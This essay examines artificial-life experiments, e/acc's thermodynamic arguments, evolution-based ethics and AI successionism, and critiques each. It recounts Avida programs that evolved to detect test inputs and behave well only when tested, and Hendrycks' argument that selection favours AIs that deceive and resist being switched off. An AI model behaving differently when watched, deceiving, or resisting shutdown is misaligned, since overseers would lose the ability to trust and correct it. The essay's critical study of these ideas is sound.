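Tierra and Avida both began with a self-copying program that a person had written. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started without one in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, in a very simple language whose instructions can copy and overwrite bytes. In each interaction, the system joined two randomly chosen programs, ran the result and split it in two again. It had no score and no rule that favoured copying.

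Almost nothing happened at first. In about 40% of runs, a program that copied itself over its partner arose within 16,000 rounds, and its descendants soon took over the memory. This could happen even without random mutations, because the programs altered one another. More complicated behaviour followed for a time. In another minimal language, replicators never appeared, although the researchers had shown that they were possible. Replication may be easy to start in a suitable world, but these runs don't show how far evolution continues afterwards.

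Another line of work searches for interesting simulated worlds by evaluating their images. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used an AI model trained to match pictures with descriptions. One of their searches looked for simulations whose images kept changing in ways that the model registered as new. The model replaces a human observer, and it has the same weakness as the language models used to judge what is interesting in OMNI. A simulation's appearance could keep changing forever without anything in it evolving.

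*Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) argues that such neural judges are hard to interpret. It proposes an explicit formula, based on how varied a world's local rules of change are at different scales, and uses it both to choose simulations and to analyse them. A formula is easier to check than a network, but a high score is not independent evidence that a simulation chosen for that score has become more lifelike. Polyworld's spinning agents also scored highly on the formula that selected them, so one would want to confirm the result with a different measure.

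Language models can also supply the variation. Ray noted in 1991 that programs written for Core War, a game in which pieces of code fight over a computer's memory, could copy themselves but "fortunately" could not evolve. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar and colleagues had a language model evolve such programs. In each round, the model produced variants of a program until it had one that could beat the winners of all earlier rounds. The programs became better at fighting human-written opponents they had never met. But programs from separate runs also came to behave more like one another, so someone who wanted both skill and novelty would have got only skill.

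### Whatever the score pays for

Researchers in digital evolution have long exchanged stories about programs that scored well in ways nobody wanted. Lehman and dozens of colleagues collected many of these stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

In one experiment, a program had to slow an aircraft landing on a ship while putting as little force on it as possible. The program applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator recorded zero and gave it a perfect score. In another experiment, a system for repairing software had to fix a faulty sorting program. The repaired program returned an empty list, which counted as sorted because it contained nothing out of order.

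In an early version of Polyworld, parents lost no energy when they produced a child, but the child contained energy and could be eaten. A population evolved whose members hardly moved, mated, and then ate their offspring.

The most relevant experiment for AI comes from Avida. Charles Ofria, one of its creators, wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then reproduction sped up again. The programs had evolved to recognize the inputs used in the test and to stop reproducing when they received them. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, the programs evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test. The programs could not plan or understand that they were being tested, but removing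 those that behaved badly in the test was enough to produce programs that behaved well only there.

People sent in these stories because they were surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such things happen. It also includes many cases where evolution found a better answer than its designers had imagined. But it does show that even very simple programs can exploit gaps in a score, given enough attempts.

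### If someone were trying to keep it going

The RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes and the programs in Avida had little in common except that both were under selection. In both, abilities survived when they helped with copying and tended to disappear when they didn't. I see no reason to expect otherwise in a larger world or with more intelligent inhabitants.

The plateaus in these experiments are poor evidence that evolution would also stall if a powerful AI were managing it. The worlds were small, with 3,600 programs in Avida, at most 400 agents in Geb and 60,000 bytes of memory in Tierra. None of them contained a planner trying to keep evolution going. Ray let the mutation rate kill two communities, where a planner could have lowered it as the programs grew. Once Avida's programs could perform all nine functions, a planner could have added a tenth. A powerful AI could keep making such changes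 indefinitely.

But replication and selection don't settle what a planner should add. It could reward programs for harder logic, for curing diseases or for producing longer strings of nonsense, and evolution would continue in every case. If its only goal were a good result on the activity statistics, it might not need organisms at all. Suppose a machine prints one new label on the first day, two on the second and so on, and destroys each label after 100 days. Diversity soon grows by 100 labels a day, mean activity stays near 50 days, and there are always recent labels that have lasted a while. The fossils were classified without a shadow, and by the same standard the labels belong in the same class as life on Earth.

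A shadow would make this trick harder. Channon reports that two other researchers, Stout and Spector, tried to get unlifelike systems into the third class but could not get them past the revised test. They did not have a superintelligence to help them, however, and even programs with no intelligence got past a test in Ofria's experiment.

In Tierra, the community with a parasite kept twice as many program sizes as the one without. An AI that valued diversity for its own sake would therefore have had good reason to introduce the parasite, and the same reasoning would favour keeping the diseases and predators of a real forest.

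## Arguments from the direction of nature

Complexity, growth and evolution all have defenders who believe that nature was heading that way long before anyone thought of building an AI. Their argument has two premises:

1. Nature tends towards X.
2. What nature tends towards is good.

It follows that powerful agents should promote X. The experiments with Tierra and Avida cast some doubt on the first premise when X is complexity, because how their programs evolved depended heavily on what the rules rewarded. But whether the trend exists is a separate question from whether trends matter, so each premise needs its own test.

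### Spencer's law of progress

The philosopher Herbert Spencer gave an early version of the argument in *Progress: Its Law and Cause* (1857), where he claimed that everything develops from the uniform to the varied. A cloud of gas becomes a solar system, an egg becomes an animal, and a tribe whose members all do the same work becomes a nation of specialists.

*The Data of Ethics* (1879) extends this to conduct. Spencer thought that animals with more evolved behaviour live longer and fuller lives and raise more of their young. He thought the most evolved conduct also lets other people live fully, so he expected evolution to lead to peaceful cooperation. He identified good conduct with highly evolved conduct. But he also assumed that life brings more pleasure than pain, and accepted that conduct that prolongs life would be bad if it didn't. His ethics therefore depends largely on the value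 of happiness, although it appears to rest on evolution.

Physics was also a problem for him. He had thought of equilibrium as the highest state of the universe, and he was in low spirits for days after the physicist John Tyndall told him that life must stop once everything reaches equilibrium. His mature theory includes a stage of dissolution, in which the products of evolution disintegrate.

### The "will of the universe"

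Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, replaces Spencer's law with modern thermodynamics. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. He turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement wants to speed up the development of technology, especially AI, and distrusts regulation.

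In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue that matter rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy. In their account, life does this well and copies itself, intelligence helps life find more energy, and markets do the same for civilizations. E/acc therefore aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilizations. It has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and its founders expect intelligence to need other kinds of bodies to reach the stars.

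The argument starts from dissipative adaptation, an idea the physicist Jeremy England developed at MIT. Jezos and bayeslord take it to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy.

### What England's equation compares

England built on a result that Gavin Crooks derived in 1999, one of a family known as fluctuation theorems. Suppose a system follows some path and releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T. Then

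P(path) / P(reversed path) = e^(Q/kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and any outside forces also run backwards in the reversed case. If Q is 10kT, the path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This is why a billiard ball that friction has stopped doesn't start rolling again. The cloth would have to return the heat in one well-aimed push.

Predicting what a system will do requires a different comparison, between two possible outcomes. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derived one for a system that starts in state I and could end in state II or state III:

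ln [P(I→II) / P(I→III)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln P_rev + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III.

| Quantity | What it measures | Which outcome it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ω | Number of microscopic arrangements | The more disordered one |
| P_rev | Chance of going back to the start | The one from which return is easier |
| Ψ | Average heat released on the way, in units of kT | The one that releases more |
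| Φ | Effect of variation in that heat | The one that releases it more reliably |

The second row looks odd, but a low barrier between two states makes travel easier in both directions.

If reaching II releases 10 units more heat than reaching III and everything else is equal, II is about 22,000 times as likely as III. But if the chance of going back is smaller for II by a factor of e¹², the sum is 10 − 12 = −2, and III is about seven times as likely as II. "Everything else equal" is a strong condition. Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the chances of going back would require complete knowledge of how the system can change.

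They illustrate the favourable case with a particle that can hop over a barrier to its left or its right. An outside force makes the left barrier and the state behind it rise and fall together. The particle usually hops left when both are low, and it releases heat as it lands. With barriers of 10kT, according to their formula, it hops left 27 times as often as right. They had to design the example so that the chances of hopping back were equal.

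The particle isn't alive, and Perunov and colleagues stress that their argument makes no reference to self-replication or natural selection. The equation also counts the heat released on the way to a state, which may be a poor guide to what happens afterwards. For example, a goblet that vibrates in tune with a loud note absorbs energy until it shatters, and the shards absorb much less. Marsh's *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) cites a chemistry simulation by England and two colleagues that likewise ended in states less able to absorb work. Marsh calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" because its link to actual physical systems is unclear. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) still describes it as a hypothesis.

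### Trees, planets and black holes

A detailed critique, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, accepts England's derivation but argues that it predicts very little about life. Sunlight eventually becomes heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. Mercury receives about as much sunlight in total as Earth and turns it into heat without life. Whether life appears depends on chemical details that the equation's other terms include but don't specify. To find out whether a planet could produce life, scientists would have to study that chemistry with or without the equation.

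Commenters raised two fair objections to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*. One thought that a tree does dissipate more energy than bare ground, and the author replied that this depends on details such as the colour of the soil. Another suggested applying the equation to a smaller region, such as the air a hundred metres up. Most sunlight passes straight through that air, so a structure that absorbed it might have an advantage. The equation may well help explain why certain structures form in certain places, but e/acc needs a tendency that also covers civilizations and galaxies.

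The universe as a whole doesn't meet the equation's conditions, because no known outside force does work on it. If we count its entropy anyway, black holes contain vastly more of it than stars do. The critique's author imagines a civilization that uses all the light of the Milky Way and stops two small black holes from merging near an inhabited system. By the author's estimate, this prevents more entropy than the civilization would produce in three trillion years, over 200 times the age of the universe. If the universe has a will to produce entropy, civilization does very little to fulfill it.

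In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (2023), Verdon compares life to a fire that seeks out free energy. A real forest fire releases in hours the energy its trees stored over decades, and England's equation has no term that assigns more value to the forest than to the fire. It also has no term for intelligence or economic growth. Jezos and bayeslord add intelligence and growth through separate claims, for example that markets find resources better than planners do. These claims may be true, but they need evidence from economics and history.

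### Has life become more complex?

Biology might provide the trend that thermodynamics does not. The first cells had no brains, but some of their descendants do. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* quotes the physicist Paul Davies, who holds that the tree of life always "points upwards".

But random change alone could produce such a rise, so the Polyworld researchers also ran worlds without selection. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pictured the rise as a random walk away from a wall, the minimum complexity a living thing needs. Suppose many lineages start at the wall, with a complexity of 0. At each step, a lineage's complexity rises or falls by 1 with equal probability, except that a lineage at 0 stays there instead of falling.

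| Steps | Most common complexity | Average | Level reached by the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 7.5 | About 33 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 79 | About 330 |

The average and maximum complexity of life keep rising, although no lineage above the minimum possible complexity is more likely to gain complexity than to lose it. Gould pointed out that bacteria remain the most common form of life.

Biologists can test whether something also pushes complexity upwards by studying lineages far from the wall of minimum complexity and checking whether increases outnumber decreases. The results are mixed. Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues reported in 2008 that many groups of crustaceans had independently evolved more specialized sets of limbs. But tapeworms have lost their guts, and the myxozoans, parasites related to jellyfish, have shrunk to a few cells. A trend in one feature is also weak evidence about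 the rest of the organism. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* notes that changes in complexity at one level, such as genes or organs, often fail to predict changes at another.

Any tendency toward greater complexity also seems to have limits. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (Dera, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) compared the silhouettes of 944 living specimens with 15,389 artificial shapes. The living ones occupied about 0.04% of the range and avoided the most complex, uneven shapes. Silhouettes leave out a great deal, including everything inside the body, but the paper attributes the pattern to physical, metabolic and developmental limits that would affect real organisms.

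Daniel McShea and Robert Brandon make a bolder claim in *Biology's First Law* (2010). Their zero-force evolutionary law holds that diversity and complexity tend to increase wherever there is variation and heredity, unless selection or some other constraint prevents it. By complexity, they mean only how many kinds of parts something has or how much the parts differ. They compare the process to a new picket fence, whose pickets start out alike but grow different as each gathers its own stains and chips.

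Matthen, in a review of *Biology's First Law*, finds this a useful way of thinking but doubts that it is a law. For example, a painting on an outdoor wall becomes more uniform as it fades, and in a finite population with two equally good versions of a gene, chance can eventually eliminate one. McShea and Brandon count finite population size as a constraint, but every real population is finite. *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law* (Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2012) proposes instead that complexity stays the same when no evolutionary causes act.

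Even if McShea and Brandon are right, the fence in their example becomes more complex by deteriorating, which is not the kind of change Spencer or Verdon had in mind. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* proposes a law closer to their hopes. If many configurations of a system undergo selection for some function, the system's functional information increases. But what the system becomes depends on the function. Spiegelman's RNA, for example, lost most of its length under selection for fast copying.

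### From what happens to what is good

Even if complexity has increased, that doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to increase it further. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume observed that writers on morality often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The second premise fills this gap, but it would also give people a reason to promote disease, extinction and the decay of everything they build, because nature tends towards those too. A reader of Jezos and bayeslord's essay imagined a doctor who leaves a woman's cancer untreated because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil.

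Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, rejected the premise in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He argued that the fittest organisms are only those suited to the conditions, so if the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He also argued that our immoral feelings evolved just as our moral ones did, so the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist. Huxley concluded that ethical progress depends on combating the natural process, and he later compared civilization to a garden that weeds will take over if the gardener stops working.

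G. E. Moore devoted a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) to naturalistic ethics, with Spencer as a main target. He accused Spencer of treating "more evolved" as if it meant "better". Someone can agree that a way of life is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is better. Moore allowed that evolution might happen to produce better things. But to show this, we would first have to work out what is better, and then we would no longer need to infer it from evolution.

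Many philosophers think Moore's argument is too quick. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is, and goodness might similarly turn out to be a natural property that we have to discover. But chemists had strong evidence that water is H₂O, whereas what nature tends towards is a rather poor match for what we have reason to call good.

### Betting on the survivors

Some supporters of e/acc avoid this problem by treating the trend as a forecast. According to a forum comment in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, they answer the charge of confusing "is" with "ought" by saying that anyone who fights the universe will lose. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that we will converge on whatever arrangement leads to maximal growth, so people can join in or get left behind.

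The reasoning is sound if the forecast is right, but it supports growth only as a means. A community that loves music may have to grow rich enough to defend itself, or it will lose its music. But it has no reason to give up music for growth, because it would then lose what it was growing to protect. A forecast can also be a reason to resist what it predicts, as when a town that expects a flood builds a wall.

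Other defenders value what the trend produces. Verdon calls consciousness precious and wants humanity to flourish. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) agrees that we should align with the will of the universe, but predicts that explaining life and consciousness will require new physics. Its case for e/acc evidently doesn't depend on England's equation. Valuing conscious life is a better foundation, because it lets us judge each technology by what it does for conscious beings.

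The two replies would support each other if growth reliably favoured consciousness. Jezos and bayeslord predict that it will, because unconscious forms of intelligence will be at a disadvantage, but they offer no evidence. Verdon also proposes measuring civilization's progress by energy, which he considers objective and hard to game. Although energy use is hard to fake, an AI that maximized it could waste the energy, for example by covering the land with electric heaters where there was nobody to warm.

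### Helping what cannot be stopped

If the tendency is as strong as its defenders say, it is unclear why it needs a movement to support it. Verdon compares thermodynamics to gravity, which people have to obey whether they believe in it or not. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes the movement's manifesto as saying that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped".

Verdon answers that the trend is statistical and that people who believe in a better future make it more likely. This is coherent, since people can hasten something that would happen anyway. But the more people can change the odds of an outcome, the weaker the claim that it is inevitable. If civilization has a 99.9% chance of continuing to grow whatever anyone does, all the movement's work can add at most 0.1 percentage points. If that work could raise the chance from 40% to 60%, people have a choice, and those who prefer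 a slower or gentler future can work for that instead. An accelerationist could still say that speed matters, but would have to explain why sooner is better.

Moore made a related argument against Spencer. He said that natural selection is a law in the sense that certain results follow under certain conditions, but that evolution as Spencer understood it is a period of history that happened because the conditions were right, and nothing guarantees that they will last. A sufficiently powerful AI could change those conditions. It could stop every lineage on Earth from evolving or breed a million new ones, and the past four billion years of evolution wouldn't help much to predict which it would do.

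## Continued evolution as the goal

The goal of continued evolution is for variation, inheritance and selection to persist indefinitely, regardless of which lineages carry them. A lineage can be a species, a family of programs or a series of machine designs, and it doesn't have to descend from humans. Someone who values evolution might ask a powerful AI to keep it going because nothing guarantees that it will last.

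### Three goals under one name

People who want evolution to continue may want persistence, where some lineage always survives; selection, where variants never stop competing to leave descendants; or expansion, where minds and their capacities keep growing.

A powerful AI could pursue any one of these without the others. Suppose rival civilizations have weapons with a 1% chance of ending life in any century. An AI guardian could disarm them, stop every population from changing and reduce the risk to 0.01%.

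| | Rivals go on competing | Guardian ends competition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that life lasts another 10,000 years | 37% | 99% |
| Expected duration of selection | 10,000 years | None |
| Growth of minds | Possible until the end | None |

An AI that valued persistence would install the guardian, while one that valued selection would fight it, even though competition would probably destroy all life within 10,000 years. An AI that valued expansion might prefer a different guardian, which kept the peace but let people redesign themselves, so that minds could grow without having to compete for survival.

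The highest-scoring states differ just as much. For persistence, the best state might be hardy bacteria sealed in rock on thousands of worlds. For selection, Spiegelman's tubes of RNA would be enough, as long as a machine kept supplying them with enzyme. Expansion comes closest to what most admirers of evolution want, but an AI would need a way to measure capacity, and obvious measures such as computing power would be highest in a world filled with processors.

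### Manifestos for evolution

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn wrote in 1989, describes evolution as a series of metasystem transitions. In each one, separate systems join under a new level of control, as cells did when they formed animals. Turchin and Joslyn think conscious effort has now replaced natural selection, because people can vary and select ideas in their heads. They want everyone to protect humanity and the living world, and to leave as much room as possible for "continued integration and evolution".

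They expect some people to connect their nervous systems and become immortal "super-beings". Genetic evolution had to destroy old bodies to make room for new ones, but a brain that creates ideas is more useful alive, so "for the purpose of evolution there is no sense in killing humans". This argument depends on human brains being the source of creativity. If machines became a better source, the same reasoning would support destroying people to make room for machines.

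Turchin and Joslyn insist that joining a super-being must be voluntary, and they expect most people to decline. Those people would live as "human plankton" while the super-beings controlled the universe. In the manifesto, they admit that integration conflicts with freedom. Too little integration leads to an evolutionary dead end, but so does totalitarianism, because it suppresses creativity. Turchin and Joslyn hope for a solution like that of multicellular organisms, whose cells keep their own metabolism. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, since an animal's cells also destroy themselves when the body signals that it no longer needs them.

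Stewart (2008), in *The Evolutionary Manifesto*, argues that evolution tends to increase both the scale of cooperation and evolvability, the ability to discover useful adaptations. Both help with almost any challenge. For example, life organized across a whole planet could deflect an asteroid, which the dinosaurs could not do. Stewart wants humanity to form a unified global society. He also wants people to free themselves, partly through meditation, from the desires that evolution and upbringing gave them, so that they can want whatever evolutionary success requires.

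Stewart denies that he is deriving an "ought" from an "is". In his view, people already favour life over oblivion, and they use facts about evolution only to work out how to act on that value. This avoids the mistake Moore found in Spencer. But favouring life over oblivion is a reason only for life to persist, and Stewart asks for much more. His global society would "repeatedly sacrifice what it is for what it can become", so it could lose most of what people love today. He replies that if life on Earth disappeared, everything humanity had experienced would be for nothing. Many people would disagree, since a happy childhood is worth having even if no trace of it remains in a billion years.

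In *The Beginning and the End* (2014), Clément Vidal, who developed the ethics of logical depth with Delahaye, takes the ultimate good to be the endless continuation of evolution in the universe. Because the stars will eventually burn out, he considers whether intelligent life could create new universes where evolution would start again. This would not save anyone who now takes part in evolution.

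### Worthy successors

More recent proposals are specifically about AI. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues that the purpose of developing AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind, an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future in their place.

Faggella wants this successor to increase potentia, a word he takes from the philosopher Spinoza. He uses it for all the powers that help living things persist, from shells and claws to memory and mathematics. An unconscious machine could have more of these powers than any animal. But Faggella, who discussed the traits of a worthy successor with Wright (2026) in *AI After Us*, also requires the successor to be conscious. If he has to add consciousness separately, potentia alone doesn't capture what he values.

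The requirement is also hard to apply. The title of Faggella's interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes the decision depend on whether AI is conscious, which nobody yet knows how to establish. *Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not*, Faggella's interview with the philosopher Susan Schneider, explores why a chatbot can talk convincingly about consciousness without having any. People deciding whether to hand over power therefore couldn't find out whether an AI is conscious by asking it.

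None of the manifestos makes consciousness part of the goal. Turchin and Joslyn want to preserve the creative core of each person because it drives evolution. Stewart values conscious planning but says the calm awareness he recommends is "a means to an end, not an end in itself". Vidal's process could continue without any awareness.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, doesn't mention consciousness either when he argues for succession in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument has four steps:

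1. No government or organization runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AIs or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. The fourth step is the weakest, since the most intelligent people do not run most countries, although the gap in intelligence between people and a superintelligence could be far larger than the gaps among people. Sutton acknowledges that the four steps, even if right, don't show that succession would be good, and he gives separate reasons for welcoming it. He sees the universe passing from an age of replication, in which people make children without understanding how intelligence works, to an age of design, in which AIs design other AIs.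 He thinks we can choose to regard these AIs as our offspring and be proud of them.

Sutton's future would expand minds, but it might not continue evolution in the strict sense. He says that AIs may not replicate, and a machine designed from scratch inherits no traits. Selection would continue only if designers kept copying and altering the designs that worked.

Patel objects that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and we would worry about handing power to future people who shared their views. Sutton replies that humanity's record is poor and most people have little influence, so he is open to change. But he also wants the change to be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This is hard to combine with the first step of his argument, because if nobody runs the world, nobody can guarantee that people who refuse to be succeeded will get their way.

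Sutton recommends decentralized cooperation over centralized control based on fear in *The future of AI*. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also said that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves and that it might be fitting in some contexts to regard them as citizens.

### How competition could remove enjoyment

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about control. He describes how evolution could keep producing more complex and intelligent things while eliminating everything we value. He doesn't predict this, but he thinks nobody has good grounds for confidence that it won't happen.

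He considers past progress weak evidence that progress will continue. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, everyone looking back on evolution would live on a planet where it survived. A reliable trend could also end when conditions change.

One of Bostrom's scenarios begins with uploading, or scanning a human brain and running it as software. Uploads can copy themselves, and engineers learn to separate their minds into modules. An upload that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module, then a language module to express its thoughts, and finally an executive module to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves lose business to more efficient competitors. In the end there may be a rich and sophisticated economy made of modules, none of which is conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody is left to benefit from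 the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks conscious machines could matter just as much.

In the other scenario the workers remain conscious but do nothing except repetitive work. Humour, love, sport and music once helped our ancestors to reproduce, or came along with traits that did. If endless drudgery makes future minds more competitive, these pleasures could disappear.

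The danger is easy to miss because people today are poorly adapted to the modern world. Someone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks, but few people have that goal. Human reproduction is also slow, so economies have been able to grow faster than populations. Uploads would not have that limit. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be more than eight billion after 33 days. No economy could keep up, so average income would fall towards the cost of staying in operation, and even small luxuries could become a disadvantage.

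Suppose agents that enjoy life spend a tenth of their potential growth on enjoyment, so their wealth grows by 4.5% a year while that of the others grows by 5%. If they start with 99% of all wealth, their share falls to half after about 960 years and to 1% after about 1,930. If the same growth takes a day instead of a year, their share falls to 1% in just over five years. The agents that enjoy life might still be richer than at the start, and Bostrom distinguishes this outcome from extinction, but he considers it a disaster too because the others would have taken most of the resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

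A hopeful reply is that showing off will always be an advantage. Peacocks grow extravagant tails to prove their fitness, and humans may have developed music and wit partly for similar reasons. Bostrom has three doubts about this. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and software can reproduce without sex. Auditors might verify an agent's qualities more easily, much as a bank checks a borrower's statements instead of judging their wealth by their watch. And some displays are worthless in themselves, such as gang violence or the public destruction of wealth.

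The scenarios are most convincing if awareness and enjoyment make minds less competitive. The first fails if every mind capable of running a company has to be conscious, and the second fails if happy workers are more productive. Nobody knows whether either condition holds. Bostrom needs only this uncertainty, because he is arguing against the belief that evolution can be relied on to produce good outcomes without intervention.

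### Why Bostrom wants a single authority

Bostrom considers two ways of protecting agents that enjoy life. The first is to stop pure competitors from arising. Error-correcting codes could prevent copying mistakes, but not the unexpected results of learning, enhancement or combining modules. To prevent those too, a society would have to ban nearly all experiments. In addition, some people alive now would copy themselves without limit if they could, and he sees no ethical way to remove them.

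The second option is to change what succeeds. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize whole, conscious minds. Agents would still use modules where they were most valuable. Bostrom doubts that a free market would do this by itself. More productive agents might seize property or influence the law, the original agents' values might change over generations, and each person who wanted enjoyment to survive would leave others to pay for it.

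But a country with such a tax would grow more slowly than one without it. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals, and countries with the tax would shrink or abandon it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. This could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could keep the tax without being outgrown.

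Bostrom admits that a singleton could also become an oppressive regime that nobody could ever remove. This is a serious risk, and his case for accepting it depends on how quickly gentler societies would lose. If defence were much easier than attack, a slow-growing country could survive for a very long time without a singleton. Bostrom would reply that its faster rivals would still take most of space.

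His singleton resembles the guardian in the table, but it doesn't have to end selection. Variants could keep competing inside it under rules that rewarded enjoyment. An AI that valued only continued selection would have no reason to prefer these rules, which people could live with, to the harsh ones.

### Better descendants, or worse ones

The economist Robin Hanson studied the same kind of future and found it less bleak. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes an economy of brain emulations, mostly copies of a small number of very productive people. They earn little more than it costs to run them and spend most of their time working. But they have friends, fall in love and mostly find their lives worth living, as Hanson thinks most poor people in history did. He regards our wealthy era as a brief exception, a "dream time" when people can keep beliefs and habits that don't help them survive.

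Hanson also worries about selection becoming too weak. He has argued more recently that the world's cultures are merging and face less pressure to adapt, so they may drift into harmful habits, with falling birth rates as a warning sign. He thinks of AI as a kind of descendant and points out that human descendants would probably also come to have values we dislike, so someone who fears all such change would have to fear the distant future even without AI.

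This is a good answer to people who imagine that human values would stay fixed without AI. But Hanson is comfortable with emulations because they have whole human minds. He assumes that brains are too complicated to take apart and improve much, at least in the period he describes. Bostrom's outsourcers appear when that assumption fails. An AI doesn't start with a human mind, so the history of poor but cheerful people is weak evidence about AI.

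Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution needs variation, inheritance and differences in success. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies keep those that perform best. Hendrycks expects this to favour AIs that gain influence, deceive when it helps them and are hard to switch off, whatever their designers intended.

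Dogs are a counterexample. People controlled which dogs bred, and dogs became friendly. Customers may likewise choose AIs that are honest and helpful. Hendrycks worries that competition takes this control away from people. If one company has a person check every decision and its rival lets an AI decide in a second, the careful company may lose its customers before anyone learns which approach was safer. He recommends giving AIs better goals, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. The last is close to Bostrom's plan to change what succeeds.

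### What selection costs the losers

Life on Earth is evidence of how selection affects the beings it acts on. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of her offspring live to breed. The philosopher Oscar Horta argues that suffering in nature probably outweighs happiness because so many animals die soon after they start life, often by starving or being eaten. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng reached a similar conclusion in 1995 from a model of why feelings evolve.

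Ng later changed his mind about the model. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in it, and the corrected version leaves open whether suffering or enjoyment is greater. A simplified example shows why. Suppose success has to feel better than failure by a fixed amount to motivate an animal, and 1,000 young fail for each one that succeeds. If intense feelings use up energy, the cheapest arrangement is to make the common feeling mild and the rare one strong. The totals then depend on how quickly the cost rises with intensity:

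| Cost of a feeling is proportional to | Total suffering for each unit of enjoyment |
|---|---|
| Intensity to the power 1.5 | 0.001 |
| Intensity squared | 1 |
| Intensity cubed | About 32 |

Nobody has measured how much wild animals suffer. It is also unclear whether newly hatched fish can feel anything, and if they can't, most of the early deaths involve no suffering. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that wild animals' lives are bad on balance, but it does support the weaker claim that natural selection can work well while vast numbers of animals die young, and that nothing in the process limits how much they suffer.

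Defenders of continued evolution can reply that future selection needn't be so cruel. Turchin and Joslyn want people to discard ideas instead of bodies, and Stewart hopes foresight will replace blind trial and error. Both would be great improvements in how evolution happens, but someone who wants them for the animals' sake is relying on a value other than continued evolution. An AI that cared only about keeping selection going would adopt the kinder method if it worked better. If conscious programs competed harder when they feared deletion, the AI would have a reason to keep them afraid.

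### The argument over successionism

Successionism, a name coined by the researcher Andrew Critch, is now openly debated. Futurism cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people hold the view, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". The same article says that Google co-founder Larry Page told guests at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The story comes from Tegmark's recollection.

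The view combines two claims that people can accept or reject separately. The first is that AIs should steer the future instead of humans. The second is that a universe in which only AIs felt anything could be at least as good as ours. Someone might believe that AIs could have wonderful lives and still want people to govern themselves.

The 2026 blog post that ridiculed entropy and negentropy as goals also imagines a visitor who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants. The plastic version will have more of whatever people say they like about forests, such as greenness or birdsong. A reader answered that plastic plants are obviously worse and described a better forest, with redwood-sized trees that are easy to climb, fireflies to light the paths and no mosquitoes. Few people would refuse the reader's forest, but there people who love forests judge the result, whereas the visitor has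 replaced their judgement with a list of properties. A successor that people would gladly choose after long acquaintance is like the reader's forest, while a formula for potentia that an AI maximizes is more like the visitor's list.

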